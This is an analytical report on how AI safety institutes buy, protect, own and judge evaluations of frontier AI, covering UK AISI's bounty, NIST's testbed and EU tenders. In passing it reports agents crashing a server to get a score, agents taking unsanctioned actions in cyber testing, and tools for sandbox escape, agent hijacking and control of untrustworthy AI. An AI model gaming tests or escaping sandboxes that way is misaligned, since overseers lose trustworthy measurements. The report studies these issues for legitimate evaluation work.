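Inspect Evals remains open to users but has since become less open to contributors. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection and accepts code only from people it has approved in advance, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Others can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them.

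UK AISI has continued to share tools more freely than new tests. It released Inspect and later published an *Engineering Playbook* of the methods behind its evaluations. Publishing tools is less likely to compromise an evaluation than publishing tests, because an agent gains no obvious advantage from having read the software that runs a test, unless it finds a way to attack that software.

### Leaks through applicants

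An open call makes secrecy harder, because people have to know something about the tests before they can offer to build them. People could pick up ideas for tests from UK AISI's recorded question sessions, from other applicants it introduced them to, or at the London design sprint. Emergent Behaviour's author discussed a possible test on a public blog before the deadline. Applicants whose designs failed Stage 1 could presumably have used them elsewhere.

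Most of this exposed ideas rather than finished tests, which limits the damage. Someone who knows that UK AISI has an imitation ticket site still doesn't know the timetable, the fares or the right answer. If the builder can change the number of trains and generate new fares, even a leaked copy of the site is much less useful for cheating. A puzzle with a single clever solution is much more vulnerable, because one sentence in a blog post can reveal it.

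The finished files were a bigger risk. Builders had the code on their own computers, in private online copies and in the logs of successful runs, which could contain a complete solution. UK AISI could control its own collection but not the builders' copies. Contract terms may have specified how builders had to store or destroy those copies, but such terms only help if people follow them. A stray copy might turn up in training data years later with no sign of where it came from.

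### Between open and secret

Test owners can keep a test partly private. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) distinguishes tests that are fully public, public without the answers, private but open to researchers, and closed. Withholding only the answers works well when they are hard to work out. It would do little to protect the invoice test, since any competent person could add up the invoices.

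Owners can also publish part of a test. The makers of FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of whether answers stick to a given document, released half their questions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* explains that a tester can then compare a model's scores on the two halves. If the halves were equally hard, a score of 80% on the public half and 60% on the private half would suggest contamination. For hazardous material, *BioDisclose* (2026) separates the parts by risk. It sets out a plan to publish the scoring rules, the analysis code and cleaned-up descriptions of all 24 scenarios, and to restrict access to the rest.

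*BioTIER* (2026), another biological benchmark, notes that most policies assume material is either public or private and offer little guidance on giving verified researchers access. An institute could let a university team audit its tests on the institute's own computers, but it would have to vet the team and supervise the work, and a small staff might prefer to spend that time testing models.

NIST opened a closed testbed, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISI, runs the testbed. Outsiders can supply either a private dataset with a task or a model to test. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects both as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive but unclassified material, and publishes the results, so readers can see each named model's scores but not the data. Dataset contributors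 get careful measurements of leading models on their data, but NIST mentions no payment, so the scheme depends on people who want those measurements for their own use.

AITE is very different from dangerous capability testing. The three initial tests in NIST's *AITE Overview* cover controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), curating human genome variants, and emergencies in public safety images. In each test, the model receives text and images and returns text, which is simpler to host than an agent with a sandbox and tools. NIST (2026) reported results from one model at launch, and the agency eventually wants hundreds of tests. AITE also requires both model owners and data owners to trust NIST.

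CAISI is looking into methods that would require less trust. On 27 March 2026, it announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on data that its owner doesn't want to hand over (CAISI, 2026). They plan to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national security reasons. CAISI reported no completed tests when it signed the agreement.

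*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes one way to do this with PySyft, the OpenMined software that CAISI named. The developer's model and the tester's questions go into a hardware enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The test runs there, so the developer never sees the questions and the tester never gets the model. The computing overhead is below 5%, according to the paper. Keeping tests off the web doesn't hide them from the developers of the models being tested, but a system like this could do so for UK AISI.

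An enclave could also make cheating harder to catch. Hamin and Edelman found their cases by searching transcripts and recommend that other testers do the same. If an enclave released only a final score, nobody would see that an agent had crashed the server to get it. The two sides could agree to release the transcripts to the tester or to run a checking program inside the enclave, but they would have to do so before the test began.

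## Who owns a purchased evaluation and what it is used for

A builder's agreement with UK AISI determines whether they can publish, reuse or resell a test after selling it to the institute. Wang and colleagues' bounty page referred applicants to a linked document for "details around IP [intellectual property] and payout". That document was probably *Request for Evaluations and Agent Scaffolding: Extreme Risks from Frontier AI*, which Arcadia Impact named in its design sprint announcement. Searches found no public copy, so it is unclear whether builders handed over their copyright, licensed their tests or agreed to something else.

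Paying for an evaluation doesn't by itself make UK AISI its owner. Under British copyright law, a freelance programmer owns the code they write for a customer until they sign the copyright away in writing. If they wrote it as part of a job, their employer usually owns it. A Contracts Finder notice covers Smarter Society's administration of the £2.3 million evaluation fund. If that fund paid for the bounty, some builders may have signed with Smarter Society instead of UK AISI.

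### The rights in one test

The buyer of a test can acquire several different rights: the copyright, a licence to use the test, and the rights to modify, publish, resell and take credit for it. The buyer and seller can divide these rights as they like.

The copyright owner decides who else may copy the files. Wang and colleagues were interested in "purchasing or licensing" scaffolds, so they were open to deals in which the seller kept ownership. A company with other customers would presumably have preferred such a deal. When they discussed evaluations, Wang and colleagues wrote only about submissions and payments. Black and colleagues included no ownership clause in the evaluation standard.

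Copyright covers the code and text of the imitation ticket site, but not the idea of testing an agent on such a site. A builder who had signed away the copyright could therefore still write a new ticket site from scratch, unless they had also promised not to.

UK AISI wanted to run the tests it accepted on new models, so it must have had permission to use them. It isn't known how long that permission lasts or whether it covers anyone else. In May 2026, UK AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings. If a builder had licensed a test to the British institute alone, staff would have to ask the builder before sharing it with the Australians.

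The evidence is strongest for UK AISI's right to modify the evaluations. Black and colleagues required builders to supply notes that would help with "future development of the evaluation", and UK AISI's staff would try to automate any test that needed manual set-up. They could hardly do this without permission to change the code. But a licence can include that permission, so the institute's promise to maintain the tests is not evidence that it owned them.

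Neither the bounty page nor the standard prohibits publishing or reselling a test. UK AISI kept its own copies private, so builders could have guessed that it wanted them to do the same. Any ban must have been in the missing document or a separate agreement.

A seller must also hold the rights to what they sell. On the revised page, UK AISI invited people to convert existing scaffolds to Inspect. Someone who converts another developer's scaffold can sell their own new code, but the original licence still governs the rest. In a contest it ran with Scale AI, the Center for AI Safety made entrants warrant that their work was original and that they owned any copyright in it. UK AISI could have asked for the same promise from someone building a new test, but not from someone converting a scaffold.

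Credit is easy for a buyer to give and can matter a lot to a student. Wang and colleagues offered builders compensation and a chance to "shape the measurement and governance" of advanced AI, but didn't promise to acknowledge them publicly. British law gives many authors a right to be named, but that right doesn't cover computer programs, so a builder who wanted credit for their code would have needed a term in the agreement requiring it.

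### Ownership in UK AISI's grants and contracts

UK AISI used different ownership rules in its other programmes around the same time.

| Programme | Size | Purpose | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety grants | Up to £200,000 each; £8.5 million in total | Protecting society and infrastructure from the risks of AI use | The recipient, who must share them |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 each | Filling gaps in UK AISI's priority research areas | Not stated on the public grant page |
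| Alignment Project | Usually £50,000 to £1 million each; £15 million in total | Keeping AI systems from taking harmful actions | The recipient, but the funders get a broad licence |
| Faculty contract of December 2024 | Redacted | Redacted | UK AISI, but Faculty can ask to reuse them |

The Systemic AI Safety grants have the most open rule. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a list of answers for applicants, recipients own what they produce but must make every reasonable effort to share the knowledge publicly. They must also release any software under an open source licence, unless they agree otherwise in writing with UKRI, the national research funder that helped run the scheme. This made sense for a programme meant to build a new research field and support groups the institute had "little awareness of". Computer Weekly put the programme's total funding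 at £8.5 million. The 20 grants announced in April 2025 would account for at most £4 million of that, and UK AISI planned larger grants for a second phase.

Recipients of Alignment Project money also own their results, but the project gets a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use them, which it can pass on to others, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The guidance calls this licence "irrecoverable", presumably meaning irrevocable. It is non-exclusive, so recipients can license the same work to anyone else. The funders decide on publication limits case by case, partly because some of the money is venture capital, and investors who take equity in a company may not want it to publish everything.

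The Challenge Fund was closer to the bounty in subject, since its aims included new "tools, evaluations, and mitigations". It opened on 5 March 2025, ten days before the bounty's submission deadline, and Contracts Finder (2025) lists its closing date as 1 August. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025) refers applicants to a separate pack for the detailed terms. The fund normally paid at the end of a project, once UK AISI had approved a final report. Like bounty builders, researchers therefore had to cover their costs in the meantime, but only universities, research bodies and non-profits could apply to the fund.

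UK AISI owns the intellectual property developed under at least one of its procurement contracts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) is an order to Faculty, a London AI company, dated 20 December 2024, when bounty applicants were waiting for decisions on their designs. Faculty has a perpetual licence to use the intellectual property, but must notify the institute before any reuse, and the institute can refuse "with reasonable justification". The government blacked out the subject of the contract before publishing it, so the work may have nothing to do with evaluations.

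The two sides seem to have added that clause for this particular job. Two months earlier, the institute hired Faculty to help with a survey of AI safeguards, and the AI Safety Institute's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) for that contract lists no special terms.

The bounty's terms could have resembled any of these, or none. The Systemic grants' rule is the least likely, because it would have required builders to publish their software and UK AISI wanted a private suite. A licence like the Alignment Project's would have let UK AISI use the tests without owning them, but builders would have had to promise separately to keep them private.

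### Testing for a decision or for a publication

Wang and colleagues wanted the evaluations for assessing future models and setting "capabilities thresholds", which are levels of ability at which a developer or government has decided in advance to act, for example by adding stronger safeguards. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already described how tests of dangerous capabilities could fit into AI governance. Arcadia Impact told participants in its sprint that they would design tasks that "will be used in pre-deployment testing", although UK AISI had not yet accepted any of the designs.

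Academics usually publish a benchmark so that other people will cite it, run it and rank models on it, which gives them a reason to work on something new. Suppose UK AISI can test whether an agent can open an account with a cloud company, but not whether it can pay for a server. A payment test might use the same methods as five published benchmarks and not interest a journal's reviewers, but still be the most useful thing a builder could offer the institute. The bounty was also for "novel" evaluations, but a test could be novel in that sense simply by covering a skill that UK AISI couldn't yet measure.

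On its revised bounty page, UK AISI linked to examples of high-quality tasks, including those in SWE-bench, but warned that they didn't always match the risks it had chosen. An excellent software repair benchmark, for example, may reveal little about self-replication.

The intended use also affects how hard the tasks should be. A benchmark for ranking models needs tasks of widely varying difficulty, so that it can distinguish among weak models as well as among strong ones. To check whether a model has reached a threshold, a tester learns most from tasks close to the level that would trigger action, and needs enough runs to defend the result.

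A minister who asks a company to delay a release needs better evidence than someone reading a leaderboard, who may not mind if two models are in the wrong order. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and a new model passes 12 of 20 independent runs. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would do at least that well about 25% of the time, so the developer could reasonably object that the result was luck. If the new model passes 60 of 100 runs, the score is still 60%, but a model with a true rate of 50% would do at least that well only about 3% of the time.

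Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a private funder's case for more research on such tests, points out that researchers don't yet understand how different capabilities relate to one another. Running the tests more times can't fix this, and it is a problem for UK AISI's plan to base thresholds on more detailed tests. An agent might be able to open an account, pay for a server and copy files, but nobody knows how high its scores on those three tests have to be before it can copy itself in the real world. A threshold set too low will raise false alarms, and with one set too high, the warning may come too late.

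*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) raises the more basic objection that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. An agent that fails to buy the right train ticket, for example, might succeed with a better scaffold. The paper also argues that testers can't robustly assess the risks of autonomous systems with current methods, and the bounty was about those risks.

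If that is right, Wang and colleagues were too hopeful when they wrote that a more comprehensive suite would give "assurance that we are covering all possible risks". More tests can cover more of the risks that staff have thought of. A high score can justify action, but a low score is a weaker reason for doing nothing. This is less of a problem for researchers who only want to rank models, because they can compare them under the same conditions without claiming to have found any model's limit.

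UK AISI continued to buy evaluations for decision-makers after the bounty. The Find a Tender notice for its £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities describes research and evaluations that will "support key decision-makers" on AI security risks. The institute received 18 bids and weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%.

It also makes public benchmarks. In June 2026, it announced RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, in five languages, by text and speech. Training a model to do better on RealityTest may well make it more honest with users, so publishing the test can be useful in itself.

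### A researcher who wants to publish

Suppose a doctoral student sold UK AISI the imitation ticket site for £9,000 (60 hours at £150) and now wants to publish it as part of a thesis. Other researchers need the code to reproduce the results. UK AISI wants to keep the code out of training data, at least for the 12 to 24 months that Black and colleagues hoped a test would stay hard.

The rule for the Systemic grants would require the student to publish. Under the Alignment Project's terms, the student would own the site but would need to ask about restrictions first. A clause like Faculty's would require the student to notify UK AISI, which could refuse for a good reason. The fact that staff still rely on the test is a good reason in its first year, but a much weaker one once every new model passes.

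If publication forced UK AISI to replace the site, it would pay roughly another £9,000, plus £2,000 for computing and the time of its reviewers. It could also no longer compare new models with old ones on the same test. The student's loss is harder to put a figure on, but universities hire researchers largely on their publications, and a two-year delay is about half the length of a typical British doctorate.

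The two sides can often avoid the conflict by splitting the test. The student publishes the software with one set of timetables and fares, and UK AISI keeps another set private. Other researchers may then find faults in the published code, which would give the institute free help. This doesn't work for a test that depends on a single trick. The student and the institute could instead agree on a date after which the student can publish everything. They should do so before the student starts building, while the student can still easily choose a different thesis project.

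### A firm that sells to both sides

UK AISI was buying testing work from firms before the bounty. Contracts Finder (2024) lists a contract for "Cyber Evaluation, Safeguarding Analysis and Advisory work", which the government gave to one supplier without a competition in January 2024. Its value later rose from £195,434 to £293,151. The developers whose models UK AISI tests are obvious customers for the same kind of work.

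There is a good case for letting a firm sell the same evaluation to both UK AISI and an AI developer. Suppose it costs £20,000 to build a mock company network for cyber-security tests, and UK AISI will pay £15,000. The firm would lose £5,000, so it probably wouldn't build the network. If a developer also pays £15,000, the firm makes £10,000, and UK AISI gets a test that would otherwise not exist. The developer can also find a dangerous ability earlier and add safeguards before release.

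But UK AISI can no longer treat the test as an independent check. The developer could train its model to do badly on this network, even if the model could still break into many others. The firm also has a conflict of interest. If most of its income comes from developers, it has a reason not to build tests that embarrass them.

How much it matters who has access to a test depends on what the buyer uses it for. In the red-teaming challenge that UK AISI sponsored, Gray Swan gave participants' attacks to the developers who had helped pay for the challenge, which was sensible because they could use the attacks to fix their models. But if UK AISI uses a test to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, giving the developer a copy beforehand makes the result much less reliable.

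A non-exclusive licence like the Alignment Project's wouldn't let UK AISI stop the second sale, but a right to refuse reuse, like the one in the Faculty contract, probably would. The institute could also demand exclusive use from the start, as the European Commission later did for the tools it requested. That would cost more. In the example, the firm would need £20,000 to break even and £30,000 to make as much profit as it would from two sales.

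It would be cheaper for the firm to sell the two customers different versions, with the same software but different weaknesses and hidden files. It could also wait to sell to the developer until UK AISI has finished testing that developer's model, although the next model might then be trained on the test. Either way, the firm should tell UK AISI who else has a copy, because otherwise the institute's staff can't tell how far to trust a low score.

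## Does buying evaluations show that a state cannot build them?

State capacity is a government's ability to do what it sets out to do. For evaluations, that ability has five parts: specifying the test, building it, running it, judging the results and maintaining it. With the invoice test, an institute first has to decide why sorting invoices matters and what a pass would prove. Somebody has to write the instruction and the scoring program, and somebody has to run the test on new models without letting an agent out of the sandbox. The institute has to judge whether seven passes out of ten is cause for concern. Later it has to repair the test when software changes, and replace it once every model passes.

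UK AISI's bounty mainly paid for building evaluations, which suggests an argument against the institutes. A state able to build evaluations would not buy them, and AI safety institutes do buy them, so their states must be unable to build them. The argument is valid and the purchases are on public record, so it depends on whether a capable state would refuse to buy.

The answer also depends on what "able" means. A team that can build one good test in a month may be unable to build a hundred by spring, in subjects from virology to power grids. Its purchases would then show a shortage of staff rather than a lack of skill.

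### Why a capable government might buy

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should provide a service itself rather than hire a contractor. They point out that the choice wouldn't matter if a contract could cover every eventuality, because the government could get the same result either way. Real contracts leave some situations out, and whoever controls the work decides what happens in those situations.

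In their model, the person doing the work can look for ways to improve quality or cut costs, and some cost cuts harm quality without breaking the contract. Suppose a builder thinks of a better scoring method worth £10,000 to the institute, after any extra cost. A contractor has to negotiate a new price for it, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally, so the contractor gets £5,000. An employee is in a weaker position because the institute can replace them and still use part of the idea. If half the idea's value depends on the employee staying, the two sides split only that half, and the employee gets £2,500.

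If the builder finds a shortcut that saves £4,000 but makes the test £3,000 less useful, a contractor keeps the full £4,000 and the institute bears the loss. An employee would need the institute's permission to take the shortcut, so the two would bargain over the net gain of £1,000, and the employee would get £250.

Let *q* be the value of the quality improvements, *c* the costs saved and *d* the damage that the savings do to quality. Society gains *q + c − d*. The contractor receives *q*/2 + *c*, and the employee receives λ(*q + c − d*)/2, where λ is the share of an idea's value that depends on the employee staying. The contractor therefore tries harder than the employee to save money, and at least as hard to improve quality, but ignores *d*. Hart and colleagues conclude that contractors always cost less in this model, but the quality of their work may be better or worse.

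Hart and colleagues recommend buying weapons, because a government can write performance requirements into the contract and better designs matter a great deal. They recommend keeping foreign policy in-house, because nobody can list in advance what diplomats will have to do. In both cases the government could employ people to do the work, and the model compares only the incentives of employees and contractors. A government that could do the work itself might therefore still buy it, so buying alone doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

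Evaluations fall between these two cases. A program can check that a test runs in Inspect, but not that it measures the right skill. These gaps also let builders save work in ways that make a test worse. UK AISI's standard required only one successful run per category, so a builder could save a day by leaving the other variants unchecked. On this theory, an institute can sensibly buy tests if its own staff review them closely.

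Buying can also make a state unable to build, even if it was able to when it started buying. A government that buys all its weapons for fifty years may end up with nobody on its staff who can design one.

Incentives aside, one practical reason to buy evaluations is speed. According to Contracts Finder, bidding to administer UK AISI's £2.3 million evaluation fund closed on 9 October 2024, and the work began 12 days later. Few governments could recruit a team that quickly. But contracts can be slow too. A cyber-security contract that UK AISI awarded on 10 January 2025 didn't start until 13 March.

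UK AISI gave breadth as its reason for the bounty, and the evaluation fund was meant to "massively increase" the number of tests. At 50 hours each, 300 new tests would take 15,000 hours, or roughly nine people working for a year. A team of 30 researchers could do that, but it would take almost a third of their time that year, and they also had models to test.

An institute needs some kinds of rare expertise only briefly. If it wants a score from human experts for comparison on a chemistry test, it has to find several chemists for a few days each. Employing them permanently would be wasteful, and the people who wrote the test can't take it themselves.

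Governments often set budgets a year at a time, and an institute that isn't sure of next year's money can sign a one-year contract more safely than it can create permanent jobs. Governments can also struggle to match private-sector pay. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the EU's AI Act, said that most member states were "almost broke" and losing technical experts to better-paying companies. Zenner was discussing national regulators, not the European Commission.

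This last reason partly supports the argument that a state that buys evaluations cannot build them. A government that buys because contractors are quicker could still have built the test itself. One that buys because it can't pay experts enough to join lacks people it needs to build the test, even if the cause is its pay scale and not ignorance.

Buying evaluations is weak evidence that an institute cannot build them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of institutes that cannot build evaluations buy some, and so do 80% of those that can. Someone who put the chance of inability at 50% would raise it to about 54% after learning of a purchase. What the institute bought, and what it did itself, are much more informative.

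### What Britain bought and what it built

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signs UK AISI's contracts. Five of those with published values show the range of its purchases.

| Purchase | Supplier | Value | What the supplier provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suites of test tasks, February 2024 | Rethink Priorities | £155,012 | Finished tasks |
| Evaluation fund, October 2024 | Smarter Society | £2.3 million | Administration of the fund |
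| Mock infrastructure networks | Hack The Box | £590,500 | Networks and cyber-attack tasks |
| Chemistry and biology testing | Not named in the public listing | £950,000 | Questions, marking rubrics, expert scores and expert marking |
| Research and evaluations partner, July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | £5 million | Research and tests on cyber-security and autonomous systems |

The five contracts total about £9.0 million. DSIT allocated £66 million to UK AISI for 2025/26, so even if the institute had paid for all five that year, they would have used about 14% of its budget. The table isn't complete, so the true share may be higher, but the institute doesn't appear to buy in most of its work.

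UK AISI's staff grew quickly. When Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, arrived in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and Hogarth described that hiring under the heading "First, we built state capacity". According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. Some of its leaders previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so public pay didn't deter everyone.

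UK AISI kept buying tests well after its early recruitment, and the largest contract in the table came in July 2025. If it had bought tests only because it lacked people to build them, its purchases should have shrunk as its staff grew. Perhaps the institute's ambitions grew faster than its staff, or perhaps a larger staff could supervise more outside work.

UK AISI had also built a good deal by then. It released Inspect in April 2024, more than six months before the bounty, and announced the self-replication benchmark *RepliBench* in April 2025. It followed these with the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, for testing agents securely, and ControlArena, a library for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

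Other governments and independent evaluators chose to use Inspect, which is better evidence of the British government's scientific capability than a minister's statement. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, claimed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that Britain was "building scientific capability inside government", but a minister would be expected to praise the department's own institute.

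These achievements show that the British state can build some evaluations, but they are weaker evidence about particular fields. *RepliBench* doesn't show whether the same staff could have written a good test on nerve agents, and the institute bought a lot in that field. It sought outside help to "develop and conduct" chemistry and biology evaluations through a DSIT tender, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, and it also bought the £950,000 package of questions and expert marking.

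Even there, the institute kept some control over the design. UK AISI promised to give the supplier "detailed guidance" for each item in the £950,000 contract. Its order for a mock company network was stricter. UK AISI (2025) required tasks that ran in Inspect, a working solution to each, an automatic grader, scores from human testers and an estimate of the expertise each task needed. The supplier also could not test the tasks on any model whose provider kept logs, a precaution missing from the standard for bounty builders. An institute needs to know a lot about building tests to write such an order. DSIT's *Cyber Evaluations*, the Hack The Box contract, has similar terms.

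Another purchase supports the sceptics. Under DSIT's *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research*, the supplier had to plan a comprehensive suite of tests for catastrophic misuse and explain why it was comprehensive. The supplier would also advise officials on how to use the tests and comment on other evaluations. The department was therefore paying for help in deciding what to test and judging evaluations, which it would need to do well even if it only bought them.

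### Rethink Priorities, from one bidder to eighteen

The two contracts with Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, show how quickly the market changed. In February 2024 DSIT bought suites of tasks from it without a competition. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024) justifies this by stating that only Rethink Priorities could supply the work, "owing to technical reasons".

Taken literally, that is the closest any of these documents comes to admitting that the government couldn't build the evaluations itself, since it rules out the department's own researchers. But officials needed a legal reason to skip a competition, and a buyer in a hurry has an incentive to find that only one supplier will do. Three months later, UK AISI published results from its own tests in four areas, including cyber-security and autonomous systems. Some of those tests may have come from the contract,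 so we can't tell from the results what the staff could have built alone.

Eighteen organisations bid for the July 2025 contract, 13 of them small or medium-sized firms. The winner, Rethink Priorities UK, also counts as a small or medium-sized firm. The award notice on Find a Tender lists an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a final value of £5 million, but no reason for the increase. UK AISI may have asked for more work, or the bids may have been higher than it expected.

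### The European Commission's six lots

The European Commission sought a wider range of help in its 2025 *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, which was for contractors to help the AI Office enforce the Act. Five of the six lots each covered one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth covered software, cloud support and methods for testing agents. The Future of Life Institute put the total at €9.08 million.

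The contractors for the five risk lots would first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might happen and what level of ability should count as too dangerous. They would then build new evaluation tools "private to the Commission", fit existing public tests into the same framework and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. The Commission could also order red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task. Regular briefings would cover new models and incidents.

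That list touches on all five parts of state capacity except perhaps maintenance, so the Commission is the sceptics' best example among the three governments. Still, the AI Office would take part in the workshops, and the briefings would add to monitoring it already did. The tender shows that the Commission wanted help with every stage, but it does not show that the Commission could do none of them itself.

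The contractors' work could have serious consequences, because the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model (Article 92) and then ask its developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability (Article 93). If a contractor suggests a threshold and a model crosses it, the developer may lose European customers. Its lawyers will ask why the threshold was set there. Officials who relied on a workshop report they didn't fully understand would struggle to answer, even if the report was right.

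A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists as partners SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three subcontractors would provide threat modelling, CBRN expertise and test engineering. FAR.AI also had a subcontract for red-teaming on the manipulation lot. Searches did not find the lead winners of the other five lots.

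The money was modest for so much work. An equal split of the €9.08 million would have given each lot about €1.5 million. Over the three years that FAR.AI expects its work to last, that is about €500,000 a year, shared among six organisations. The actual split may have been quite different, but the total was clearly too small to fund six large laboratories.

SecureBio (2026) says it will adapt its existing tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats that existing tests miss. It will also compare models' scores with those of human experts. Reusing an existing test is much cheaper than commissioning a new one, so even a buyer that could build its own tests has a reason to buy. But a reused test can't be private to the Commission as a new one can.

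### What CAISI buys, borrows and builds

SecureBio called the European work its second major government contract for such evaluations. The first, from CAISI, the American institute, may have been one of the agreements in NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, though SecureBio didn't identify the contract. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, intended to sign basic ordering agreements with several suppliers. Such an agreement sets the terms for future orders without committing the agency to place any. Each would last a year, with four possible one-year extensions, so NIST could keep suppliers available for up to five years and stop at the end of any year.

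CAISI also sought help running tests. Hansen reported for MeriTalk that in 2026 NIST asked which companies could host open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run. It wanted firms that could set up a newly released model quickly, handle sudden increases in use and avoid keeping the data that passed through. NIST was only surveying the market at that stage and expected to award a contract later in the year. Renting computers this way shows that an institute is short of equipment, not that it cannot design a test.

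CAISI gets some tests without buying or building them. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists research and data agreements with METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio and several universities that give CAISI access to private benchmarks. CAISI can also share improved versions of its partners' tests. The argument that a state must be unable to build evaluations if it buys them leaves out such agreements, although they may suit a small institute best.

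CAISI has also built its own tests. To study agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, its staff built a replica of Google's office software from scratch and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They later built a system that attacks a model repeatedly, keeping and varying the most successful attacks, to measure how much effort it takes to break each model's defences. In a recruitment notice of December 2025, CAISI described "developing, running, and interpreting" evaluations in cyber-security, chemistry and biology as its own work. It was seeking engineers and biosecurity experts for this work, which could mean that it was growing or that it was short of them.

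Reliable figures for CAISI's funding are hard to find. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*, a page with a machine-written summary, gives an early budget of $10 million and a request for $82.7 million for the 2025 financial year, but doesn't show that Congress granted the request. If the lower figure is roughly right, CAISI started with far less than the British institute had in 2025/26, and a shortage of money would explain much of its borrowing.

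### Which parts of capacity money can buy

Building an evaluation is the easiest part to buy, because the institute receives something it can inspect. Money also buys much of what is needed to run one, especially computing. But UK AISI found on its cyber-security tasks that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A richer institute can therefore find more of what a model can do than a poor one, but each equal gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. If doubling from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds three points, the next three points take another 20 million, and the three after that take another 40 million.

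Running a test safely takes sound design and configuration as well as equipment. In August 2026, UK AISI acknowledged that its own test design and configuration had partly enabled agents to take unsanctioned actions (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

Even a large collection of bought tests would soon be of little use if nobody repaired them. An institute can pay for maintenance, but it will need to keep paying. Black and colleagues required bounty submissions to include notes that would help UK AISI's staff maintain the tests themselves. This brings the institute closer to in-house capacity, provided it has enough staff to read the notes and fix the code.

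Specifying what to test for is harder to hand over because priorities change. Hart and colleagues argued against contracting out foreign policy because the government would have to renegotiate whenever its policy changed, and the contractor could charge heavily for agreeing. When UK AISI changed its focus during the bounty, it could reassign its own researchers, but it would have had to honour or renegotiate any agreement with an outside builder. A contractor can still suggest which dangers to test for, as long as the institute keeps the final choice, which is easier with short contracts.

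Judging evaluations is the hardest part of the work to buy. An institute that can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one can hire an adviser, but then it has to judge the adviser. It can reduce the problem by asking two advisers independently, but if they disagree, someone inside the government still has to decide.

A detailed contract doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Hart and colleagues describe Esmor, a company that ran an American immigration detention centre. The contract specified the kinds of staff Esmor should hire, but its terms still allowed the company to employ people whose experience was in guarding warehouses. Esmor also broke the training requirements. The immigration service had officials on the premises but failed to enforce the contract, and in 1995 the detainees rioted. The failure of a badly made evaluation would be harder to notice, because the institute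 might simply report, wrongly, that a model was safe.

UK AISI seems to have kept enough of this ability for the bounty. Seven of its staff wrote the standard, and its technical staff reviewed submissions. An outside firm probably handled the payments, but that is little evidence of whether the institute could build a test, because administering a fund takes different skills.

### Depending on a few suppliers

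SecureBio supplies tests to the European Commission and CAISI, and also shares private benchmarks with CAISI. Rethink Priorities won British contracts in 2024 and 2025. Governments that rely on the same specialists may also share the same mistakes. If SecureBio overlooked one way a model could help somebody grow a virus, CAISI and the Commission might both get reassuring results, and each might treat the other's result as independent confirmation.

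Suppliers in a small pool can also raise their prices or lose their best people to an AI company. The institute then faces the bargaining problem that Hart and colleagues describe, because it can't easily take its work elsewhere. A similar problem can arise with ordinary services. In June 2026, DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue security and programme support inside UK AISI because, it said, the work needed "immediate continuity" (DSIT, 2026). The department could hardly have bargained hard with a supplier it needed to keep that month.

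A defender of buying can reply that a standing market is a form of state capacity. If capacity means being able to do what one sets out to do, a government that can order a sound test and receive it in two months has that capacity, even if outsiders write the code. The British contracts give this reply some support. In early 2024 the department claimed that only one organisation could do the work, and less than a year and a half later it had 18 bidders. Government spending, including the bounty, may have helped create that competition by giving small groups a reason to enter the field.

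But the 18 bids show only that many organisations wanted the contract, and few of them may have been able to carry it out well. Suppliers that depend on a few government buyers could also go out of business after a single budget cut.

Competition helps only a buyer who can recognise quality. Hart and colleagues expect it to work better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. An institute with expert reviewers can drop a supplier whose tests are repeatedly poor. An institute without such reviewers would probably choose on price and reputation, and might keep buying poor tests from a firm with a good name.
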